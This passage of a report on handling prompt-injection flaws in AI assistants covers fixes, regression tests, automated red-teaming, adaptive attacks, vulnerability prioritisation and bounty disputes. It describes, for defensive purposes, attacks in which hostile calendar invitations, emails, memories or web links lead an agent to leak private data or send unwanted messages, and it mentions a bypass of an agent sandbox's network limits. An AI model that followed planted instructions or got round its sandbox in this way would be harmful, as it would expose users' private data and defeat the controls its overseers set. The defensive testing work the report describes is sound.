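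A limit in code is much easier to check. Engineers can leave the language model out of the test and have a simple program request every forbidden action directly, as if an attacker had already taken complete control of the assistant. They still have to find every route the limit needs to block, but they no longer have to guess what an attacker might write.

Companies should also let the original reporter attack the fix before they announce it. CISA and its partners suggest that finders help check fixes, and the ShadowLeak case supports this. Radware found and reported a way round the fix within 23 days of OpenAI's notice. OpenAI might have learned of the gap before the first attack became public if it had shown Radware the new rule in August. The reporter may want to be paid for this work, but that would probably cost less than handling a second report.

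No search can rule out every variant, so the engineers need a stopping point. They could close the report once they have tested every listed way out and the limits hold, and open a separate task for anything they postponed. If they closed it as soon as the original invitation stopped working, people who read the ticket later would not see the remaining problem.

### Quick fixes or structural ones?

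A quick, narrow fix is easiest to justify in the first few days. It can stop people who are copying a known attack, it rarely breaks a feature, and engineers can remove it if it causes trouble. Some narrow fixes also solve the whole problem. SearchLeak's late filter was an ordinary bug with a standard remedy, which Varonis describes as cleaning the output at the moment the browser displays it. Redesigning the whole assistant to correct that bug would have been excessive.

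Narrow fixes take up more engineering time as variants keep arriving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the email company spends 5 engineer-days on each new variant of the calendar attack, while a proper limit on outgoing data would take 60. The limit saves engineering time only after 12 variants, and a manager might reasonably doubt that there will be so many. But customers could be harmed well before then. If there is a 10% chance that a criminal uses each variant before anyone reports it, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, after seven variants and 72% after twelve. Because each delay puts private mail at risk, the company should not wait until the limit would save engineering time.

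Structural fixes take longer to build, and customers lose features or have to approve more actions. Suppose the email company has 100,000 customers whose assistants each send two messages a week to new addresses. If each approval takes ten seconds, customers together spend about 556 hours a week approving messages. Most will see only harmless messages and may stop reading the requests.

The company could ask for approval only when the assistant has read a stranger's content in the same session and wants to send out private data. If this applies to one message in fifty, the total falls to about 11 hours a week, and each request deserves more attention. But ZombieAgent shows that instructions planted in an assistant's memory can take effect in a later session, in which the assistant has read nothing from a stranger. The rule would miss this attack unless the engineers also treated such memories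 as untrusted.

Gruss told Goldman that the long-term answer was either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. Researchers are working on models that do this, but a company whose product is leaking data can't wait for them. Limits outside the model are available now and would remain useful even if the models improved.

Most of the evidence that narrow fixes fail comes from companies that sell security products or services, such as Radware, Varonis and Aim, and their reports tend to emphasise the danger. Radware's (2026) announcement of ZombieAgent quoted one of its executives as saying that attackers were already exploiting the "dangerous blind spot" around AI agents, but gave no example. Microsoft recorded no exploitation of SearchLeak or CoSnitch, and Varonis had seen no exploitation of CoSnitch either.

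The technical findings are more credible than the warnings. Microsoft published advisories for EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, and OpenAI's own engineers now argue for limiting the damage from successful manipulation. However, these cases can't show how often narrow fixes fail, because security companies have much more reason to write about a fix they bypassed than one that held.

For the calendar flaw, the company should use both kinds of fix, keeping the emergency measures in place until it has built and tested a control on everything that leaves the account. It should make the structural work a separate task with an owner and a due date, because the pressure to finish will fall sharply once the reported attack stops working.

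## How does a report become a lasting test?

A fix for the calendar flaw may later stop working. The email company could switch to a model that is more likely to follow instructions in invitations, or an engineer could give the assistant a new way to send data that bypasses the approval step. To notice this before an attacker does, the company needs a regression test, which it keeps and reruns to check that an old flaw has not returned.

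The simplest regression test replays the reporter's invitation and checks for a leak. That would often be enough for a bug in ordinary code, but with a language model, a passing test shows only that one wording has stopped working. Google and OpenAI have described broader methods.

### How Google turns one report into many attacks

Google's process for Workspace, its suite of office software, centres on a catalogue of vulnerabilities. Gavish says the entries come from human red teams, automated red teams, the bug bounty programme, and attacks that other people have published. Staff reproduce and classify all the findings in the same way, whether they come from outsiders or Google's own testers.

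Google then uses a generator called Simula to write variants of each new attack. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) explains how Simula works. A language model first breaks a subject into factors, then divides each factor into a tree of increasingly specific cases. For the calendar flaw, one factor might be where the attacker hides the text. That could divide into emails, documents and invitations, and invitations into titles, descriptions and attachments. Simula picks a branch from each tree, writes an instruction that combines them, and generates an example. The model then checks the examples and rejects or revises any that don't meet the instruction.

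An engineer can use the trees to measure coverage, which is the share of branches with at least one example. But the model can leave out a branch. Davidson and colleagues reduce this risk by asking for several proposals and having the critic add what is missing. If the tree still omits attachments, Simula will never write an attack that uses one, even though coverage could be 100%. An engineer should therefore compare the tree with a list of everything the assistant reads.

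Google splits the variants into a training set, which it uses to retrain its detectors, and a validation set, which it holds back to test them. It also uses variants to refine the instructions for defences that rely on language models. Finally, it uses standard test material to simulate attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs, with and without each new defence.

Workspace has several layers of defence that can each stop an attack. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists classifiers that filter out hostile content, reminders that keep the model on the user's task, removal of suspicious links, and requests for confirmation. Engineers can measure what one layer adds by running the whole system with and without it. Testing that layer alone would also count attacks that the other layers already stop.

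The run without the new defence also checks the test itself. The reporter's invitation leaked data in about 30% of tries, so 20 tries with the defence switched off should produce about six leaks. Getting none by chance would happen less than once in a thousand times, so if there are no leaks, the test is probably broken, and a clean result with the defence switched on doesn't show that the defence works.

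### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI searches for attacks on Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, before anyone reports them. It trained a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning, a method in which the model learns from its successes and failures. The attacking model proposes hostile text, and a simulator returns a record of how the agent would respond, including reasoning that outsiders can't see. The attacking model revises the text several times before settling on a final version. In one attack it found, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

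When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against it, focusing on attacks that currently work. Engineers also study the records for weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or in its safety instructions. One such discovery led OpenAI to release a retrained agent and stronger safeguards in December 2025. The company can use techniques from real attacks in the same process, and presumably techniques from outsiders' reports too.

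OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that did not appear in its human red-team campaign or in outside reports. Simula could miss such strategies when it expands a known attack. But the email company already has a report and needs to know whether its fix holds, so it should start with variants of the reported attack and then add an attacker that adapts.

OpenAI has since built a stronger attacker, GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training scenarios that include hostile text in email bodies and calendar descriptions. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker succeeded against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios modelled on the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

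OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and held some back to test it. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept a whole dataset from each area of use, and everything involving coding agents, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the held-out set. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Readers who saw only one of these results would get a very different impression of the model than those who saw both.

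### What the companies published

| Company and product | What it measured | What it published | What it left unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Workspace (April 2026) | Simulated attacks on whole apps, with and without each new defence | A 75% boost in generating synthetic data, and a statement that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often | Success rates, number of variants, pass threshold |
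| OpenAI, Atlas (December 2025) | Automated attacks on the browser agent | A worked example and the release of a retrained agent | Success rates, number of tests, pass threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Automated and human attacks, general ability, refusals of legitimate requests | Success rates on several sets of attacks | Pass threshold |

Google's only figure measures how efficiently it produces test data. Google gives no success rate for its defences, so outsiders can't tell whether a new layer stops half of the remaining attacks or nearly all of them.

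Anthropic has published more about its browser agent. According to VentureBeat, professional red teamers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training, making ten attempts in each. With extended reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 0.5% is about six successes in 1,290 attempts, which could have come from one environment or from six. Anthropic therefore also reported the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. That share is more useful for deciding what to repair, because an attacker can keep returning to an environment where an attack has worked.

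### Writing the gap-closing task

The coverage review showed that nobody at the email company had tested hostile invitations. If the task were only "add calendar tests", someone could add a single test invitation and close the task. No company appears to have published a complete task of this kind, so the format and numbers below are invented.

| Part of the task | For the calendar flaw |
|---|---|
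| Gap | No test sends hostile text in an invitation and checks whether private data leaves the account |
| Owner | One named engineer on the test team; the head of security approves the result |
| Surfaces | Titles, descriptions and attachments of invitations, in the web, phone and partner versions |
| Ways out | New messages, replies, web addresses and shared calendar entries |
| Variants | 40 families of attack with 30 wordings each; ten whole families held out |
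| Tries | Each of the 300 held-out wordings once; the reporter's invitation 100 times with the fix on and 20 times with it off |
| Adaptive attacks | An automated attacker gets up to 50 attempts in each of 20 scenarios |
| Pass threshold | No leaks with the fix on; no more than 2 of 200 harmless invitations wrongly blocked |
| Deadline | 30 days, and before engineers remove the emergency measures |
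| Reruns | After a new model, system prompt, filter, tool or data source; after a related report; otherwise monthly |

The results should list each surface separately, since a combined total could hide that nobody tested attachments in the phone app. The test should also vary what the user asks for. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks worked much more often when the user's request let the content determine the action. "Deal with my new invitations" is therefore a harder test than "What time is my dentist appointment?"

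The rerun conditions would have prevented the original mistake, because adding calendar access gave the assistant a new data source. The release system should start these reruns automatically, since the engineer who adds the next data source may never have heard of the calendar flaw. The monthly run is for changes the company doesn't know about, such as an update by the supplier of its model. Google DeepMind goes further by continuously running adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of its model, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*.

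At five minutes a try, the 300 held-out attacks take 25 hours of machine time, and the adaptive attacks take up to 83. If that is too long for every small release, the company could run 30 of the attacks each time and run the full set only for the changes listed in the task.

### What 300 clean tries show

If none of the 300 held-out tries leaks data, the 3/n rule puts the success rate below about 1%. This limit applies only to the kinds of attack that the generator produced for the sample.

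The company learns more from the 300 tries if each uses a different wording. If one in twenty of the generator's wordings worked every time, trying 60 wordings five times each would still leave about a 5% chance of missing them all. With 300 wordings, that chance is practically zero. Repeating a single attack is more useful for the reporter's invitation, because the company wants to compare that attack's success rate before and after the fix.

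An average attack success rate of 1% could also mean either that every attack works once in a hundred tries or that one attack in a hundred works every time. An attacker who finds a wording that always works will keep using it, so engineers should investigate any leak instead of relying on the average.

The pass threshold is so strict that a product with a true leak rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing, with at least one leak in 300 tries. The task's owner may be tempted to treat that failure as bad luck and run the test again. But repeated runs also make it easier for a worse product to pass. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of a clean result is only 5% in a single run but about 40% if the test can be run up to ten times. The company should therefore record every run and require a change to the product before anyone tries again to pass.

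### How the tests can mislead

Training a model on the reporter's invitation may only teach it to recognise that invitation. Wallace and colleagues note that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in small datasets, learning those patterns without learning to resist others. A test that replays the same text would then pass even though the flaw remained.

Giskard's *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test*, a tutorial for its testing software, demonstrates two kinds of saved test, and the email company needs both. In the first, a language model rewords many of the attacks on each run, so a fix that only recognises earlier wording can still fail. The second uses a fixed attack and a simple rule for judging the answer, which makes results easier to compare over time.

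Splitting variants into training and test sets doesn't help much if the two sets are nearly alike. If the company held out a random quarter of its 1,200 variants, a typical test attack would have more than 20 rewordings in the training set. Holding out ten whole families would give it the same number of test attacks without this overlap. Gavish does not say whether Google separates its variants by family.

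In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. Detectors built on one model scored 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.912 when Fomin excluded each dataset in turn from training and tested the detector on it. Across four models, the usual method of training and testing on the same datasets overstated performance by 8 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because a detector can learn to recognize a particular dataset instead of an attack.

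A held-out attack also becomes less useful once it leaks data and engineers adjust a filter to stop it, because they have fitted the filter to that attack. They should then move the attack to the regression tests and write a new one for the held-out set.

When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written for the Gray Swan competition, the grader recorded one success against GPT-5.6, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong. Missing a successful attack is a more dangerous error, because people are less likely to read transcripts that passed. The email company can check its grader by giving it transcripts with planted leaks, including several for each route by which data can leak. Without this check, a grader that misses every leak through shared calendar entries would report a perfect result for that route.

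Tests also need to check that a fix hasn't blocked legitimate use, because an assistant that ignored every invitation would pass all of the attack tests. OpenAI makes the same point about models that refuse more requests, and it tests for unnecessary refusals. Such checks can easily fail. Giskard's example test required a support bot to resist an attack and still answer the customer's question, but it counted any reply longer than 40 characters as an answer, so the bot passed with a refusal longer than that.

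The harmless invitations in the test should therefore resemble hostile ones. Some could contain ordinary instructions, such as "please reply with your dietary requirements". *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, found that changing the structure around prompts, for example by wrapping them in the data format that tools return, mainly increased false alarms on harmless text. Invitations also reach the assistant in a structured format, so a filter that works well on ordinary emails may block too many harmless invitations.

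Approval requests burden users even when nothing is blocked. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how often a defence requests approval, how much of the agent's usefulness it preserves, and how much computing it adds. The email company could add a limit on approval requests to its pass threshold.

### Why a fixed set is not enough

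*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences that had done well against fixed sets of attacks mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Later studies also found that defences do worse against adapted attacks than fixed ones. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with an automated attacker whose only feedback was whether each attempt had worked. One detector had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, but 28% of the adapted attacks got through. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50% against defences that had looked strong on fixed attacks. However, the researchers measured the higher rates on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, which may explain part of the difference.

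The newest evidence is a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It reports that recent Gemini models almost always resist the attacks saved from the Gray Swan competition. But new attacks written by groups of cooperating AI agents succeeded against even the most resistant model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, in about a third of 100 scenarios.

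The researchers had switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, so the results don't mean that a third of attacks on Google's products would succeed. To count as a success, an attack also had to make the model call a particular tool with particular inputs. The call had to be unrelated to the user's task, but it could be harmless. The results depended heavily on the attackers' strength and number of attempts. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in 87 of the 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts, and in 66 when the attackers could make up to 320. When weaker Gemini models attacked, it resisted the first 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios.

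The email company should therefore record which model its automated attacker used and how many attempts it had. The task's rerun list should also include the release of a much stronger model that attackers could use, because the assistant might pass in spring and fail in autumn even if nobody at the company has changed anything.

An automated attacker may find nothing because it is a poor attacker. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injections, tried an existing automated attack on the models it was testing, and in most cases the attack made no progress. The paper does not count this in the method's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". The email company can at least check that its attacker succeeds when the fix is switched off.

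Fixed sets of attacks are still useful for regression testing because they take few resources to run, and an old attack that starts working again is a clear sign of a fault. But the sets matter less when the fix is a limit in code, which engineers can test by requesting forbidden actions directly. Ma and colleagues found that some defences of this general type, which restrict what an agent may do, held up even against adapted attacks.

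### Who decides that the flaw is fixed?

Companies usually announce a fix in a sentence or two. SecurityWeek, for example, reports that Google confirmed it had mitigated an indirect prompt injection flaw that the company Noma found. Customers can't tell from such a statement whether the fix stops only the reported attack or all attacks that use the same route.

At the email company, someone other than the person who built the fix should approve closing the report. The approver first needs to check that the tests ran on the product customers will have. If the emergency measures were still on, those measures, rather than the new fix, may have stopped the attacks. The engineers should switch them off in a private copy, run the tests again, and only then remove them for customers. A few tries with a test account on the live service can confirm that the fix has reached it. Customers who haven't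 updated the phone app may still have the old version.

The original reporter should then try to break the fix. The nearest published example concerns safeguards against misuse, not data leaks. OpenAI says Britain's AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change its products, policy enforcement and classifiers. OpenAI improved its monitoring and tested it against universal jailbreaks the institute had found.

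A reporter is more useful if they change the original attack, as Radware did when it got round the fix for ShadowLeak. Repeating the same attack adds little because ten failed tries are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%, and the company's own tests have already set a much lower limit. The company should explain what it changed, provide a test account with the fix installed, and agree with the reporter on a fee and a testing period of perhaps two weeks. If the reporter declines, another outsider can do the work.

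Closing a report shouldn't require the reporter's approval, because some reporters will lose interest and others will disagree about what counts as fixed. If the reporter gets data out again, the engineers can reopen the report if the fix should have stopped the new attack, or open a new report if not. In either case, they add the attack to the regression tests.

The closing entry should record what was tested, what happened and what was left untested, so that an engineer who reads it a year later knows what to test first. For the calendar flaw, it might read: "We found no leaks in 300 held-out tries or in 20 adaptive scenarios of up to 50 attempts each. The reporter tried for two weeks without success. We did not test attachments in the partner version."

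## When should a known gap wait?

The email company closed the calendar report after its engineers built the missing tests. It could instead have postponed the tests. Most companies know of more gaps than their engineers can close, and AI-written reports add to the workload. Some coverage reviews should therefore end in a prioritisation decision, which is a recorded choice of whether and when to close a gap.

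Companies publish almost nothing about how they rank gaps in their tests. The best-documented methods rank vulnerabilities, but they are useful here because a gap matters only for the vulnerabilities it may hide.

### Four reasons to wait

If the company already knew about the flaw, reviewers examine its earlier decision to leave the flaw open. Nobody needs to write a test for a flaw the company already knows about, but that knowledge is no reason to delay the fix.

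A planned redesign may soon remove the vulnerable part, making tests for it useless. Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to an agent on the user's computer, is an example. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes how a malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run commands on that computer, or on another one signed in to the same account. Weizman reported this to Anthropic on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October, which left the flaw exploitable for more than five months.

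Anthropic had some reason to rank the flaw below an attack that needs only an email, because an attacker first had to control an extension in the victim's browser. But Weizman, whose company sells security products, says two other Claude features allow the same attack by design. If so, retiring Dispatch leaves the weakness in those features. A company that waits for a redesign should check that the redesign covers every affected product, and set a date for building a separate fix if it is late.

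The harm may also be too small to justify the work. Suppose hostile text in an invitation could change the colour of a calendar entry and do nothing else. Few customers would want engineers to spend a week on that. The engineers do need to be sure that the text can't do anything more, since ZombieAgent got data out of ChatGPT through something as harmless-looking as a choice between web addresses.

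Finally, other gaps may matter more. This is probably the most common reason to wait, and the hardest to check, because managers often compare gaps without writing the comparison down.

### Postponing, accepting and calling it intended

A company that leaves a gap open can mean three different things by it. The distinctions below are this report's own.

| Decision | What the company has concluded | What it still has to do |
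|---|---|---|
| Postponing | The gap needs closing, but other work comes first | Set a date and limit the harm until then |
| Accepting the risk | Closing the gap would cost more than it is worth | Review the decision regularly and when the product changes |
| Declaring the behaviour intended | There is no flaw | Tell users what the product does, since they now carry the risk |

A company that postpones a fix without setting a date easily ends up accepting the flaw without anyone having approved that decision. Calling the behaviour intended has a more lasting effect, because the issue leaves the list of known flaws and nobody will review it. A company can test whether that label is justified by describing the behaviour in the product's documentation. If the email company called the calendar flaw intended, it would have to tell customers that strangers can direct their assistant by sending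 an invitation. If a company would be embarrassed to publish that, the behaviour is a flaw it would rather not fix, and the company should record it as a flaw.

### SSVC: a decision tree instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) sorts vulnerabilities by urgency. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, and in 2020 the two worked on a version for government, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. Its questions depend on who is deciding, such as a supplier choosing how soon to write a fix or a customer choosing how soon to install it.

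The supplier's version is in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation*, from the university's CERT Coordination Center. The supplier answers four questions about each vulnerability:

- **Exploitation.** Is anyone using it? The answers are "none", "public proof of concept" and "active".
- **Utility.** How useful is it to an attacker? This depends on whether the attacker can automate the attack and whether each target holds a little of value or a lot.
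- **Technical impact.** Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the software, or see some or all of its information?
- **Public safety impact.** Is it minimal or significant?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Defer" means doing no work for now, and "scheduled" means fixing the vulnerability in normal maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means taking people off other projects, and "immediate" means using every available resource. Of the 36 possible combinations, 13 lead to "immediate", 14 to "out-of-cycle" and 8 to "scheduled". Only one, the mildest answer to all four questions, leads to "defer".

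With the calendar flaw, an attacker could send invitations automatically, but each mailbox holds only one person's mail. In SSVC, that combination counts as "efficient", the middle level of utility. The table shows how the outcome then depends on the other answers.

| Exploitation | Technical impact | Public safety impact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Partial or total | Minimal | Scheduled |
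| Public proof of concept | Partial | Minimal | Scheduled |
| Public proof of concept | Total | Minimal | Out-of-cycle |
| Active | Partial or total | Minimal | Out-of-cycle |
| None | Partial or total | Significant | Out-of-cycle |
| Public proof of concept or active | Partial or total | Significant | Immediate |

"Scheduled" looks lenient for a flaw that Microsoft's severity table would rate Critical. The tree gives this result partly because it puts a lot of weight on public safety and on attacks already under way, and has no separate question about privacy. The company can change the outcomes, though. CERT/CC gives the example of a combination of answers that one team handles on schedule and another out of cycle, and accepts both if each team documents its choice and applies it consistently. An email company could reasonably decide to handle any flaw that leaks customers' mail out of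 cycle.

SSVC suits AI flaws better than CVSS in one respect. Its definition of partial impact includes an "importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control", so an attack that gives full control once in a thousand tries can rank below one that always does. CERT/CC doesn't say how low the chance must be. The calendar attack would be hard to rate as partial on that basis, since it works 30% of the time and the attacker gets unlimited free tries.

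The definition of a public proof of concept is also ambiguous. A vulnerability counts as having one if it has a well-known method of exploitation. A strict reader could include every indirect prompt injection, because hiding instructions in content that a model reads is a well-known method. A looser reader would wait until someone had published an attack on the particular product. The company should choose one reading and apply it consistently.

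CERT/CC also has suppliers rank each combination of vulnerability and product separately. That would help with cases like Dispatch, where a decision about one product gives no information about the others.

SSVC leaves out the cost of the work and does not cover missing tests. The email company could adapt it by answering its questions for the worst vulnerability that a gap might plausibly hide. Nobody is known to be exploiting an undiscovered vulnerability, so the result could never be higher than "out-of-cycle", which seems about right for a gap in testing.

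### CISA's directive on federal systems

The US government applies a similar tree with fixed deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June, tells federal agencies how quickly to fix vulnerabilities in their systems. It uses four factors:

- whether the affected system is publicly exposed;
- whether the vulnerability is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV);
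- whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit;
- whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE identifier, so an agency has to answer only the first. The deadlines below condense the 16 combinations of answers listed in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Situation | Deadline |
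|---|---|
| At least three of: exposed, in KEV, automatable, total control | 3 days |
| In KEV, with at most one other factor | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, but exposed and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, and exposed only, automatable only, or automatable and giving total control | 60 days |
| None of the four, or total control only | At the system's next major upgrade or rebuild |

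If a vulnerability with a three-day deadline is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

The directive binds civilian executive-branch agencies. It exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Agencies must begin meeting the deadlines by 7 December 2026. Private companies have no such duty, although CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that everyone should follow.

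The directive will affect some AI companies indirectly. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory for providers on 7 December, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Its rules are stricter in that providers must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. They are also more flexible, because a provider does not have to remove a vulnerability completely once it has reduced it enough that attackers can no longer automate an exploit or reach the vulnerability over the internet. That suits prompt injection, which may have no complete remedy.

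The directive suits AI flaws less well because it was written with ordinary patches in mind. Wiley Rein notes that the guidance does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch, or those that attackers exploit before CISA has listed them. The directive also relies on CVE identifiers, which many AI flaws never receive, and a flaw without one can't enter the KEV catalogue even if it is widely exploited. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid for reports of flaws in their agents and then kept quiet about the flaws.

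"Publicly exposed" is also difficult to apply to an agent. Under the directive's tree, a system is exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network. A stranger can't log in to a customer's email assistant, but can send it an invitation, which it will read. If the calendar flaw counts as exposed, automatable and partial, the deadline is 14 days. If an official considers only the login page and decides the assistant isn't exposed, the deadline is 60 days. The sensible test for an agent is whether a stranger's text can reach the model.

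### Which of two gaps comes first?

Neither tree helps much when two gaps get the same ranking and only one engineer is free. The company can then estimate how much expected loss a week of work on each gap would remove. In an invented example, a company has not run tests with hostile calendar invitations (the calendar gap) or tested whether hostile text can make its billing agent pay out refunds (the refund gap). The work on each gap includes fixing what the tests find.

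| | Calendar gap | Refund gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss within a year | 10% | 2% |
| Size of the loss | $500,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Share that the work removes | 60% | 50% |
| Expected saving | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Time needed | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Saving per week of work | $15,000 | $30,000 |

The two projects save the same amount, but the refund work takes half as long, so it should go first.

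That order is easily reversed. If the chance of a refund loss is 1% instead of 2%, the gaps tie at $15,000 a week, and at 0.5% the calendar gap's figure is twice the refund gap's. The gaps also tie if the refund work overruns to two weeks, and if it takes three, the calendar gap ranks first.

The company is unlikely to be able to estimate a figure like 2% precisely from its own records. Ten years without such a loss would be consistent, at the 95% level, with an annual chance as high as 26%. Ruling out anything above 1% would take 299 years without a loss. In practice, someone guesses. A range, such as 0.5% to 4%, is better than a single guess because the company can check whether the order changes within it. Here it does, since the refund work would save between $7,500 and $60,000 a week.

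The $500,000 figure may also leave out most of the harm. If it covers only the company's own costs, and a leak would do another $1 million of damage to customers, the calendar work saves $45,000 a week and should go first. The refund figure doesn't change, because the company itself bears that loss. But a $3 million loss might put a small company out of business, which could be a good reason to close the refund gap first even if its expected saving were lower.

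The order matters less than these reversals suggest. Each gap costs about $577 in avoidable expected loss for every week it stays open. If the refund work goes first, the projects finish after one and three weeks, instead of two and three with the calendar work first. That saves one week of one gap, or about $577, and a long meeting about the order could easily cost more. Leaving either gap open for a year costs about $30,000. A manager who isn't sure which to do first can pick either, as long as they set a date for the other.

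### What the record should contain

If the refund work goes first, the company needs a record of its decision about the calendar tests. No company appears to have published such a record, so this example is invented too.

| Part | Entry for the calendar gap |
|---|---|
| Decision | Postponed until the refund tests are finished |
| Reason | Refund work saves an estimated $30,000 a week against $15,000; ranges attached |
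| Owner | The head of product security, by name |
| Temporary safeguards | Users approve all messages to new addresses; the assistant ignores invitations from strangers |
| Expiry date | 14 days from today |
| Events that reopen it | Signs of an attack in the logs; another outside report; a published attack on a similar product; a new tool or data source; a safeguard that fails or that someone removes |

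The reason should include the estimates, not just "low priority", so that a later reader can see which estimate was wrong. The owner needs enough authority to move engineers between projects, or nothing will happen when the date arrives. Someone should also test the safeguards, because the case for waiting depends on them.

When the record expires, work on the gap should begin unless someone more senior than the owner signs an extension. If the decision renewed by default, the company could postpone work on the same gap every month for years without anyone reconsidering it.

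Reopening events matter because the facts behind a ranking can change overnight. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that federal deadlines also shift as facts change, and that an agency may get more time if it takes a system off the internet. A reopened decision can likewise end in a longer wait if the company has added a better safeguard.

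### "We already knew": the Claude web-fetch flaw

Outsiders hardly ever see such records. They see a short reply to their report, and "we already knew" is one of the most frustrating. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude's chat assistant, which can draw on a user's past conversations and open web pages with a tool called web_fetch. To stop the tool from sending private data out in a web address, Anthropic allowed it to open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a previously fetched page linked to it. But whoever runs a website chooses its links, so Claude could still reveal information through the ones it followed, much as ChatGPT had done in ZombieAgent. In Paul's test, Claude revealed the user's name, employer and home town to the site.

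Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic paid no bounty because it said it had already identified the flaw internally. Anthropic later fixed the flaw by stopping web_fetch from following links in the pages it had fetched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* gives the same sequence and adds that the fix came "eventually".

The refusal is consistent with Anthropic's rules, under which only the first report of a flaw earns a reward. Vendors have a reasonable argument for such rules, since a bounty pays for information and a second report of the same flaw usually contains little that is new. If companies paid for known flaws, employees could also pass them to friends outside the company.

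Reporters object that they can't check a company's claim to have already found a flaw. A company could say this about any report to avoid paying a bounty. Even Willison, who had admired the design of web_fetch, writes only that Anthropic "claimed" to have found the flaw. The company could settle most of these doubts by showing the reporter the date and title of its internal ticket, or by letting the bounty platform inspect the ticket.

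A more serious objection is that if Anthropic had found the flaw and left it open, it had decided the fix could wait while its customers carried the risk without knowing. That decision may have been sound, because removing the ability to follow links makes the assistant less useful, and Anthropic may have been looking for a fix that would keep it. Willison doesn't say when Anthropic found the flaw, so outsiders can't tell whether it had known for a week or a year.

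Even if Anthropic already knew how the flaw worked, Paul's report also showed that an outsider could find it. Suppose a company thinks a flaw has an 80% chance of being hard to find and a 20% chance of being easy to find. It puts the chance that an outsider discovers the flaw in a given year at 5% if it is hard to find and 50% if it is easy. If an outsider then reports it within the year, the probability that it is easy to find rises from 20% to 71%. Criminals would also find an easy-to-find flaw without much difficulty, so a duplicate report should prompt the company to reconsider its decision to wait, whether or not the report earns a bounty.

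In a second case, the dispute continued even though the company could prove it had found the flaw first. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, reports that the researcher Aonan Guan found a way round the network restrictions in Claude Code's sandbox and told Anthropic on 3 April 2026. Anthropic closed his report as "a duplicate of an internal finding". It had released a fix on 31 March, and the change was visible in a public code repository. Guan accepts that timeline but objects that Anthropic published no advisory, CVE or release note, although the bypass had worked for about five and a half months. He told Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one" because users believe they have protection.

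Guan is right that finding a flaw first only settles who deserves the bounty. People who had relied on the sandbox needed to know that it might have leaked their passwords, so they could change them. A line in a public repository isn't enough notice, because few users will read it.

### "It works as designed"

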